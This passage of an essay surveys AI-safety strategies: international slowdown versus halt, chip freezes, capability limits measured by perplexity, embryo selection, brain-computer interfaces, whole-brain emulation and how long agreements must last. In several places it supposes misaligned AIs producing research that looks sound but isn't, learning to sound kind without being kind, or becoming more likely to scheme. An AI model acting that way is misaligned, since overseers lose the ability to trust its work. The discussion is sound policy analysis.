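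Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough either, because a country with advanced chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace them. China would also have to destroy the factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A president who hesitated for a few days before ordering this might lose the chance to stop anything.

A critic of the AI Futures Project adds in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the evidence would be ambiguous. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the first sign of a runaway advance might be a disagreement among experts. Governments could also use the arrangement for other purposes. For instance, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by destroying both countries' data centres even if nobody had cheated.

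The arrangement also depends on other countries. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan uses Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both have their own interests. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within China's reach but not America's, so the United States would have to trust China to stop a European project.

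Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could automatically destroy the data centres when they detected a violation, which would remove the political hesitation. But governments would have to trust an AI with the power to wreck the world economy, possibly years before the handover that the slowdown is meant to prepare them for.

### Freezing the hardware instead

Forethought would instead have governments begin by halting AI chip production and data centre construction, while letting AI improve slowly through better software. A country that broke the deal would then have far fewer chips to exploit.

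This order also keeps more options open. Governments can allow more chips later if they find that they can detect cheating reliably, but if they build the chips first and then find that they can't, they will have to destroy equipment that their economies depend on.

One drawback is that more capable software may be harder to understand. With plenty of computing power, developers can use very large models that reason in ordinary language. Getting the same ability from fewer chips may require "neuralese", a form of reasoning in numbers that people can't read directly. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. To limit leaks, Forethought suggests training methods that work only with a very large number of chips, as well as stronger security. Stronger security fits poorly with Plan A's open research, since a secret project can copy a published method without stealing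 anything.

Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software. That seems right until somebody shows that governments could detect and stop cheating within hours. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the scenario guessed that heavy restrictions on chip supply alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

### Would a halt be better?

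People who favour a halt and people who favour a slowdown both want the United States and China to start by finding and monitoring AI chips and pausing training. They disagree about what should happen after the pause. One of Plan A's authors wrote in the same discussion that a halt might be the better plan.

Slowing AI development is more complicated than halting it, because officials have to judge whether each new step is safe, whereas a halt mainly requires inspectors to check whether anyone is training a large model. In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators approve of it, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten each other and yell until China agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how countries could destroy each other's data centres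 but gives no procedure for settling disputes like this one. One of the plan's authors replied that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation, and invited better ideas.

Another commenter described how such a system might fail without anyone openly breaking the rules. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Foreign academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter. The American safety agency has only 200 staff, who are busy with complaints about bias and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency makes progress with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Tests later suggest that the method makes AIs more likely to scheme, and the president has to persuade other leaders to give up a method already in use.

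The commenter doubted that such regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. MIRI's limit on computation would avoid many of these judgements. But its draft treaty also restricts research, so officials would still have to decide which papers were dangerous.

Governments may be more willing to accept a slowdown than a halt, because a slowdown preserves much of the economic growth and keeps AI companies in business. But the difference may be smaller than it looks, because Plan A also begins with a pause in training and puts valuable property within a rival's reach. One commenter guessed that the initial stock market crash would be 30% to 50% as large as the crash from dismantling the whole AI chip industry. China might reject either deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that a rising power only about eight months behind may not believe it needs such an intrusive agreement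 to survive.

The two sides also disagree about how a halt would end. If it collapsed after 20 years, companies might rush through the remaining steps having learned little about controlling advanced AI, because there would have been none to study. Some supporters of a halt would therefore dismantle the factories and machines that make the chips, a step that Scher and colleagues decided against. A commenter estimated that rebuilding the industry and training frontier AIs again would then take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement. One of Plan A's authors replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much bigger advantage if nobody else had many. The commenter answered that spies would probably find the project, and that most chips wear out after about five years.

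Even during a lasting halt, people would need to make progress on alignment. They could rely on human researchers, or first try to make those researchers more capable. A slowdown relies on AIs for this work, but they may be misaligned and could produce research that looks sound but isn't. Some of the questions are also philosophical, such as what values to give an AI. A Plan A co-author agreed that making AIs good at philosophy may be very difficult and won't happen by default. Dai made a similar point to Buterin in 2023.

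If the AIs fail to solve alignment, Plan A turns into a halt. By then the world would have thousands of times more computing power and AIs that match the best human experts, so a breakdown of the agreement would be much more dangerous than under MIRI's treaty. Plan A is therefore the better choice only if AIs can solve alignment before the agreement fails.

### Starting with limits at home

By late 2026 the schedule in *AI 2040* looked too slow. On 10 November the AI Futures Project announced that an intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027, two years before the deal in the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had told Lawfare that he partly regretted leaving out serious domestic regulation before that deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that this would also slow China, because much Chinese progress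 builds on American work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also more optimistic about domestic rules than about international ones, though fairly pessimistic about both.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could start by temporarily forbidding companies to improve their frontier models, including models they use only internally. For instance, it could require them to spend all their computing power on running existing models. Rodriguez and Cox mention a milder rule that would reserve 80% of computing power for customers and leave 20% for research.

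Some support for limits now comes from inside the industry. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, and Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it.

Whether one government sets a capability ceiling or two set it together, they need a way to measure capability. One possible measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

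(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit would therefore set the lowest perplexity a model may reach.

But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. For example, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, could make it much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting the next word in a novel. So two models with the same perplexity could pose very different dangers.

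Even a better measure would need checking, because a company could report the score of the model it sells while using a stronger one internally. Plan A's open research would expose this, but companies that keep their training secret would have to let outsiders test their unreleased models.

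## Could enhanced or uploaded humans solve the problem?

If nobody can trust AIs to solve alignment, people will have to solve it themselves, and today's researchers may not be clever enough. Several groups therefore want to make people more capable, as Dai suggested in 2004, but they differ on what these more capable people would do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want biotechnology to produce researchers who can solve alignment. Buterin hopes that people will eventually keep pace with AI by joining their minds to machines. Some people who work on uploading hope that copies of human minds could take the place of AI. Max Schons, who led a 2025 review of the field, at first thought that AI built from human brains might share human values. He writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that he is now less sure, because AI is developing so quickly, and that he thinks emulations may be worth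 more as a tool for scientific discovery.

### Why cleverer people might succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an article that accompanies their book. They think alignment is solvable, but that researchers who believe they have solved it are very often wrong. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell a false recipe for gold from a real one. Alchemists could try again, but researchers who wrongly believe a superintelligence is safe may not get a second chance.

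A few scientists have done much better than the alchemists. Einstein worked out general relativity mainly by thinking, long before clocks on satellites showed its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves and expect an idea to work only when it does.

Einstein is an awkward example, though. His intelligence helped him find a correct theory, but it didn't stop him from spending his last three decades on a unified theory that never worked. Better judgement might come with higher intelligence, but nobody has observed a person one step beyond Einstein, so this part of the argument is a guess.

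The case for using people instead of AI is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned", because even the smartest people have much the same emotions and social instincts as everyone else. Modest enhancement would probably leave these in place. People can also tell, to some extent, who is kind and who is ruthless, as *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* points out, whereas an AI can learn to sound kind without being kind.

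But ordinary human motives include a desire for power. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab by the enhanced researchers. They would choose visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly, and have them work in an institution with good incentives. In Dai's terms, this plan relies heavily on human safety.

### What embryo selection could add

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often end up with several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each one and calculate a genetic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of DNA variants on a trait such as intelligence. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain in IQ points is about

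15 × *E*(*n*) × √(*V* / 2).

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, so it measures how far above average the best of *n* embryos is likely to be. *V* is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic score explains. The formula halves *V* because siblings differ genetically by about half as much as unrelated people do.

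For ten embryos, *E*(*n*) is about 1.54.

| Share of variation the score explains | Expected gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 points |
| 10% | 5.2 points |
| 50% | 11.5 points |

In 2018, James Lee and colleagues studied the DNA of 1.1 million people and could explain 7% to 10% of the variation in cognitive test results, which implies a gain of four to five points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points with the technology of the time. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) estimated 11.5 points for the best of ten, but they assumed far more predictive genetic scores, like those in the last row of the table.

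The formula is also somewhat optimistic. Clever parents give their children books and good schools as well as genes, so a score partly reflects upbringing, which doesn't differ between embryos of the same couple. Not every implanted embryo leads to a birth, so some parents will have to use their second or third choice. Testing more embryos has diminishing returns. With a score that explains 10% of the variation, going from ten embryos to 100 raises the gain only from about five points to about eight.

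A couple who would otherwise have had a child with an IQ of 120 could therefore hope for about 125, which is far short of one step beyond Einstein. The effect on a whole population would be larger. If every child in a generation gained five points, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple, from about 0.13% to 0.38%. The world would have many more able researchers, but their abilities would still fall within the range already seen in humans.

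Larger gains would need several rounds of selection. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos, and select again, without waiting for the embryos to grow into adults. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add as many as 65 points. Nobody has done this with human cells, and a score that works for people alive today may fail for a combination of genes that no living person has.

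Every method that starts with an embryo also takes a generation. A child conceived in 2027 would be about 12 when the AIs in *AI 2040* take over part of the government's authority, and would reach a research career around 2050. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and write that enhancement would not help with a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They say it could work only after a halt that gave the new researchers years or decades to work.

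### Editing genes and connecting brains

Gene editing could in principle add more than selection, because it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry, but a large gain would take many edits. As an invented example, suppose an edit adds 0.2 points if it targets a variant that matters, and only half of the edits do. A gain of 30 points would then take about 300 edits. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a harmful change elsewhere in the DNA, the chance of at least one such change is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

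A gene-editing entrepreneur commented on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* that making many edits at once is a key technology for enhancing both embryos and adults, and that their company had found several new ways to make editing more efficient. The entrepreneur had turned to enhancing adults at the end of 2023, fearing that there wouldn't be time for enhanced children to grow up.

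Adult enhancement would remove most of the delay, but it is harder. The editing tools would have to reach a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and many of the relevant genes probably act while the brain is growing. The law is another obstacle. A Chinese court jailed the scientist who in 2018 produced the first gene-edited babies, though he had tried to change only one gene. Even the entrepreneur thought alignment would most likely come from clever people working on it now, but he wanted a plan ready in case the world pauses AI development.

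Brain-computer interfaces work on adults too. They read electrical signals from the brain and turn them into commands for a machine, and some can also send signals back. So far they have mostly restored abilities that people had lost. For example, Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) worked with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, and implants let her communicate at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal conversation.

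Going beyond normal ability would require connecting to many more neurons. According to Schons, implanted electrodes usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time, or about one in every 86 million in the brain. Adding more electrodes is hard because each needle damages the tissue it passes through.

### Could people merge with AI?

Buterin's plan begins with AI tools. People would then use virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces to exchange information with their AI more and more quickly. Eventually, superintelligence would be "a tightly coupled combination of machines and us". He wants AI to resemble "mecha suits for the human mind", powerful machines that move only as the person inside them intends.

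An engineer designing a bridge with an AI today types a request, reads the answer and types a correction. With a direct connection, the AI might detect her doubt about a support and offer alternatives before she put the doubt into words. She could supervise much more work, and the AI would be less likely to misunderstand her.

But the engineer's brain would still run at its usual speed. By Gwern's formula, if her thinking takes a tenth of the time a job needs, she and her AI can finish it at most ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes. A rival who lets an AI work without an engineer has no such limit. Merging can therefore keep people in control only if AI improves slowly, if human judgement makes the work noticeably better, or if everyone agrees to keep people involved.

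A two-way connection would also give a hostile AI access to its user's mind. Dai's worry about persuasion would become more serious, because the AI could measure each message's effect directly in the brain. And the plan doesn't avoid the alignment problem, since a person who depends on an AI for most of her thinking needs it to be honest.

### How an upload would work

An upload would not run on a slow biological brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is a roadmap for creating uploads. All the serious methods of uploading destroy the original brain.

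Uploading starts with a scan. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice under a microscope. Experts at the workshop that led to the roadmap thought the images would need to show details as small as 5 nanometres across.

In the next step, reconstruction, software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice, and marks the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.

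Researchers turn the diagram into a model by writing equations that describe when each neuron fires and how its connections change with experience. A computer then runs the model with a simulated body and surroundings, so that the upload can see, hear and act.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that uploading a brain does not require understanding how the whole brain produces thought. A programmer can get an old video game to run on a new computer by copying the behaviour of the original chips, without knowing how to play the game. Similarly, a correct list of neurons, connections and rules should be enough to run a brain. This assumes that the details below some level can be summarised. For instance, it might be possible to describe what a synapse does with a few numbers instead of tracking each of its molecules. If no such level exists, uploading is impossible.

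An upload also has to produce its behavior in the same way as the original person. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate that person's style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would remember the holiday or know that it had forgotten.

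Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical human from one with the memories and skills of a particular person. The difference matters for alignment research because a laboratory that wants to copy a trusted scientist needs that scientist's knowledge and character. But Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

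### From a fly to a mouse

Scientists published the first connectome in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons. The largest complete one so far, which covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, took a decade. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

Simulating a fly's brain from its wiring diagram also requires rules for how the neurons behave. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues tried very simple rules, giving every neuron the same properties and setting the strength of each connection by counting its synapses (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network much as it does in a feeding fly, which is impressive for such a crude model. But most of the simulated brain was silent, according to Schons, and the model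 could not fly, learn or court a mate.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems made the bolder claim that it had connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model came from Shiu's paper and that Eon had not released the link to the body, which was the new part. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

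In September, people began posting videos of simulated flies playing computer games. Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked at the projects whose code he could find. The fly that seemed to play the music game Beat Saber had trained on a single track and made little use of its vision. In other projects, a flexible program on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior. He concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. A connectome shows how many synapses link two neurons but not how strong or fast they are, and it leaves out the electrical properties of each cell.

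Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. In 2025 a large consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. That sample contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people had checked only a small fraction of the neurons. According to Princeton University (2025), the scientists also used their data to build a "digital twin" on which they can try out ideas before testing them on real mice. The twin learned to predict recorded activity, which makes it more like the diary chatbot than an emulation. The largest comparable human sample is also a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Dr Collman, a scientist quoted by The New York Times (2025), does not expect the human brain to be mapped "anytime soon".

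In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that also runs AI. Simulating five minutes took ten hours. But the team guessed most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher. The scan was about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and the simulation gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of synapses.

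### What AI has sped up

AI has made the biggest difference in tracing neurons. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that paying people to proofread the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation that wants to eliminate proofreading, put it at more than 95% of the total. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, has since cut this work about eightyfold. At the same wages, proofreading would now cost roughly $90 million to $260 million, about as much as the imaging.

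Expansion microscopy also helps by swelling brain tissue to as much as twenty times its size, which makes synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of proteins, so that each has its own colour and is easier to follow. With all three advances, Schons thinks a team could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

AI has helped less with the other half of the problem, finding out what the neurons do. The best microscopes can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 860,000 times as much data, and the person would have to be alive. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to do this in the foreseeable future, even for a mouse. They hope instead to learn how to infer a neuron's activity from its shape and chemistry by studying worms, fish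 and flies.

Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute, whose staff contributed to the 2025 report, also expects human emulation to take a few decades. Uploads might therefore arrive at about the same time as people who were embryos in 2027 become researchers.

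Schons doubts that AI will speed this up much, because tissue takes time to prepare and many steps must be done in order. He may be underestimating AI, which has improved faster than most people expected. But an AI that could remove all these obstacles would probably be more capable than the people it uploaded. The world would need to trust that AI first, which is the problem uploading was meant to avoid.

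### Fifty researchers at a thousand times normal speed

One reader of the 2019 list mentioned a dramatic use of uploads, as an example of a pivotal act. Somebody uploads 50 safety researchers and runs them at 1,000 times normal speed. In one calendar year they do

50 × 1,000 = 50,000 researcher-years

of work. A five-year project would take less than two days. If alignment needs a few thousand years of careful thought, they would solve it within weeks, and a short halt would be long enough.

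The hardware is a serious problem. Schons estimates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 GPUs even with the simplest model of a neuron, and would still run slowly because the chips spend most of their time passing data to one another. Fifty uploads would need a million GPUs just to approach normal speed. The Fudan simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so reaching 1,000 times normal speed would take a 120,000-fold speedup. Adding chips won't necessarily help, since more chips have more data to exchange.

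The owners could instead run 50,000 copies at normal speed for the same number of researcher-years. That would take a billion GPUs, and a chain of reasoning that takes one person five years would still take five years. The copies would also share their blind spots, as Drexler's critics would if they all came from one model.

Fast uploads would also have trouble with experiments. If training an AI took a week, they would experience a wait of 19 years. The extra speed would therefore help much more with problems that people can solve mostly by thinking than with research that relies mainly on testing models. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people have to solve alignment mostly by thinking, at least for superintelligence, because nobody can safely learn from a failed attempt.

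### Would the copies stay trustworthy?

At that speed, each upload would live through 1,000 years in one calendar year, with 49 colleagues. Nobody knows what this would do to a person. Someone who began as a careful, generous scientist might lose interest in the slower people outside, or the 50 uploads might talk each other into believing something strange.

The copy might also be wrong from the start. Hormones and drugs can change a person's mood and judgement without changing which neurons connect to which, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that most brain models still leave out this kind of chemistry. An upload with a small error might remember its childhood and seem normal in every conversation with old friends, yet make reckless decisions after a month. Whoever controls the computers could also alter an upload on purpose, or keep copying it until one copy agreed to follow orders.

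The operators could limit drift by restarting the researchers from their original saved versions after every year of experienced time, which is about every nine hours. Each new set of copies would read and check the previous set's notes. But a researcher who can never remember more than a year of work may be unable to solve a very hard problem. If uploads are people, each restart would also end the existence of 50 people. Running them at normal speed would be kinder and would let friends and colleagues outside monitor them, although it would give up most of the advantage.

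Uploads would still have an important advantage over AI, because people have thousands of years of experience with human minds and know roughly how they go wrong. That experience helps only if the copy is accurate, so anyone who planned to rely on uploads would first have to test animal emulations for much longer than a few minutes.

### Could brain research produce unsafe AI first?

Engineers might work out how the brain learns long before they could copy a person. They could then build an AI that learns as efficiently as a human but has no human feelings. Sandberg and Bostrom list better AI among the benefits of partial results from this research.

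This danger looked greater in 2008 than it does now. Companies have since built very capable AI without a detailed map of any brain, and the most advanced models owe little to research on flies or mice. While companies race to build such AI, brain research probably adds little to the risk. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

The danger would grow during a halt, because brain research could become one of the main remaining sources of new ideas about learning. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so copying its way of learning might let someone train a dangerous AI on a few unregistered chips. Governments could keep the riskiest findings secret, or allow brain mapping but restrict attempts to turn the maps into general learning methods. Either policy would slow work on emulation, which depends on knowing how neurons learn.

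### Would cleverer people just build AI faster?

Many of the cleverest people of this generation have gone to work on making AI more capable, and those of the next generation might do the same. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, accepts in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that this objection is valid, but expects enhancement to reduce the risk overall.

Part of the argument is a "reversal test". Few people think the world would be safer if everyone were less intelligent, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. But the test doesn't account for timing, since more intelligence could be useful during a halt in AI development but harmful during a race.

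Benson-Tilsen's best argument is that building a dangerous AI and building a safe one require different kinds of work. Developers can make AI more capable by trial and error, because most failures are harmless and help them decide what to try next. An attempt to make a superintelligence safe may have to succeed the first time, so it depends more on understanding the problem in advance. Additional intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps capability.

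Benson-Tilsen also suggests that cleverer developers would understand the danger and stop. If many people who were clearly more able than the developers said that superintelligence would kill everyone, the remaining developers would find it harder to continue. But if the AI Futures Project is right, the heads of the leading companies already understand the danger, and greater intelligence wouldn't remove their fear of rivals.

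Another hope is that millions of brilliant people could cure diseases and create wealth without superintelligence, leaving less reason to build it. That would weaken the commercial reasons to build it but not the military ones.

Much of the objection doesn't apply to embryo selection, because children conceived in 2027 can't speed up a race that is happening now. They would matter in the 2050s, and only if a halt or slowdown had lasted until then. But the greatest threat to such a halt would be a few people with an unusual idea and ordinary computers, and enhancement would produce more people who could have such ideas. A government that relied on enhanced researchers to solve alignment would have to hope that nearly all other enhanced people stayed away from AI, or monitor them closely.

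### Who would get access?

Benson-Tilsen's case depends on wide access to enhancement. If most people become more capable, they can more easily restrain the few who would take reckless risks. If only a small group becomes more capable, its members may escape other people's control or start to ignore what others want.

This fits poorly with Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of a small team of exceptional researchers, who would be the most capable people alive and would hold the design for a superintelligence. Governments could pay for embryo selection for anyone who wanted it, much as many already pay for some fertility treatment. That would spread the benefits in the long run, but the first enhanced adults would still be a minority for decades, because most people would have been born before it was available.

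Access to uploading would be far more unequal. If one upload takes 20,000 GPUs, only governments and large companies could run many uploads. A government could copy one loyal and talented officer 10,000 times instead of persuading 10,000 different people to obey. Giving uploads legal rights would protect them from their owners but could concentrate power further, since a party could win every election by copying its supporters. The law would therefore also have to limit copying. If a register of AI chips already existed, inspectors could use it to help enforce the limit, because it would show who had enough chips to run many copies.

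## Is buying time a success or only a precondition for one?

Enhanced researchers would need decades. Other routes need time too, because people have to install defences, negotiate treaties and check the work of AIs they don't yet trust. Supporters of these routes disagree about whether a plan that only buys time is itself a path to a good outcome or has to include what comes afterwards.

### Stepping stones and endgames

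The 2019 list includes intermediate steps toward a good outcome. Dai wrote that Research Assistants could "help pave the way" to another story, and the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver is temporary, as its name indicates. By that standard, a scenario belongs on the list if it makes a good outcome more likely, even if someone else has to work out the last step.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, set a stricter standard in 2024. It asked people who work on AI governance to describe both an endgame and a plausible strategy for reaching it. The endgame must provide existential security, a lasting state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is negligible. It must also keep humanity's options open, so a perfectly stable world dictatorship would not qualify.

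Convergence calls for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, on the grounds that a risk that never becomes negligible will almost certainly lead to catastrophe given enough time. Although nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, nuclear deterrence fails this test because it depends on leaders continuing to act rationally.

The stricter standard is useful for finding incomplete plans, but it would also rule out the arrangements that got people through the Cold War, which were worth having.

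### How long would an agreement have to last?

If an agreement has the same chance *h* of breaking down every year, its expected life is 1/*h* years.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Expected life | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% |
| 2% | 50 years | 13% |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 82% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% |

An agreement with a 2% chance of breaking down each year would probably outlive START and New START, but it would fall far short of Convergence's standard. To reach an expected life of 500 years, states would have to cut the yearly chance of breakdown to 0.2%, and even then the agreement would have an 18% chance of failing within a century.

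A breakdown doesn't always lead to disaster, though. Suppose an agreement breaks down in 2% of years, but states restore it quickly and only one breakdown in ten ends in disaster. The yearly chance of disaster is then 0.2%, which meets the standard. Halving the chance that a breakdown ends in disaster reduces the risk as much as halving the chance of a breakdown, so an agreement that is easy to restore may be as good as one that is hard to break. An overhang makes an agreement harder to restore because states have less time to react.

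The table also assumes that *h* stays constant. As training gets cheaper, more people can break the rules and inspectors find it harder to catch them. If the yearly chance of breakdown starts at 0.2% but doubles every decade, the agreement has a 50% chance of failing within about 46 years. One commenter on Convergence's proposal thought controlling data centres might be enough for only 10 or 20 years.

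### Could a halt itself be the endgame?

Convergence considers an indefinite moratorium a possible endgame, because it would remove the danger for as long as it held and people could lift it later. In *Being Against Handoverism*, a December 2026 blog post, Zvi writes that he knows of only one alternative to handoverism, or planning to let AIs take charge of the world, that isn't at least as doomed. That alternative is never to build superintelligent AI, which would make a halt the whole plan. Scher and colleagues instead want a halt that ends once people can build superintelligence safely.

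Never building superintelligence would have a downside. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that may kill him, but who will die of the disease without it.

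In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability *x*, or keep death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it increases expected lifespan if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

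Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Extinction would prevent those generations from existing, so anyone who cares about them should accept much less risk. Some people also reject the gamble for themselves. Haggstrom, a 58-year-old mathematician, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, although Bostrom's model implies that older people should generally want superintelligence sooner than younger people should.

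People could also keep some of AI's benefits during a halt by using specialised AI for medicine. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without AGI. They might then do best to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because they would be no more likely to die in that time than in ten years at today's death rates. If Dai's Interim Quality-of-Life Improver led to treatments for ageing, it would make a long pause much easier to justify.

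A halt could also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps hesitating at the edge. When the planned date arrives, the officials may prefer to wait a little longer. If they are neither old nor sick, waiting will usually be in their own interest, and their successors will probably feel the same way. To prevent this, states would have to agree in advance on the evidence that would end the halt.

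### Would researchers use the time well?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would waste much of the time it bought. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they developed theories, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. Belrose thought this work had achieved little and spread misleading ideas, and that MIRI, which led the theoretical research, had since admitted failure. In Belrose's view, progress came when researchers could experiment on large language models, for example by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Belrose expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions, and false ideas to become orthodoxy because nobody could run the experiments that would refute them.

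One critic replied that training on ratings may only teach a model to play a nicer character, without changing its goals. If so, much of the recent progress has little to do with the problem that worries people most. The critic added that MIRI's failure doesn't show that experiments will succeed, since both approaches could fail if alignment is hard enough.

A better reply is that researchers could go on studying existing models during a halt, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. The models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3, so a halt now would not return researchers to the conditions of 2019. Belrose's objection would become stronger as the halt went on, because researchers would eventually learn most of what they could from existing models.

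Bostrom also expects researchers to learn most from the real system. He predicts a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, until the easier problems run out. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pausing at that point would be difficult because the rewards of using AGI would be so close.

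Belrose's case against a pause depends on her risk estimates at least as much as on her history of alignment research. She put the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1% to 2%, and the chance that a successfully enforced global pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30% to 40%. On those estimates, even a pause that solved alignment completely would create far more risk than it removed. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 40% could accept her whole account of the years before GPT-3 and still want a pause.

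The time could also be used for things other than research. Another participant in the debate said that a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up institutions that reduce risk after it ends. More than 1,000 AI company employees asked for "the option to buy time" to improve security and oversight and to deal with new risks, in a letter Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI head Sam Altman has said that companies may have to pace development so that society can "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

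### What short delays have bought so far

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident led to the decision, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if the company hasn't made enough progress by January. But he considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

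*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

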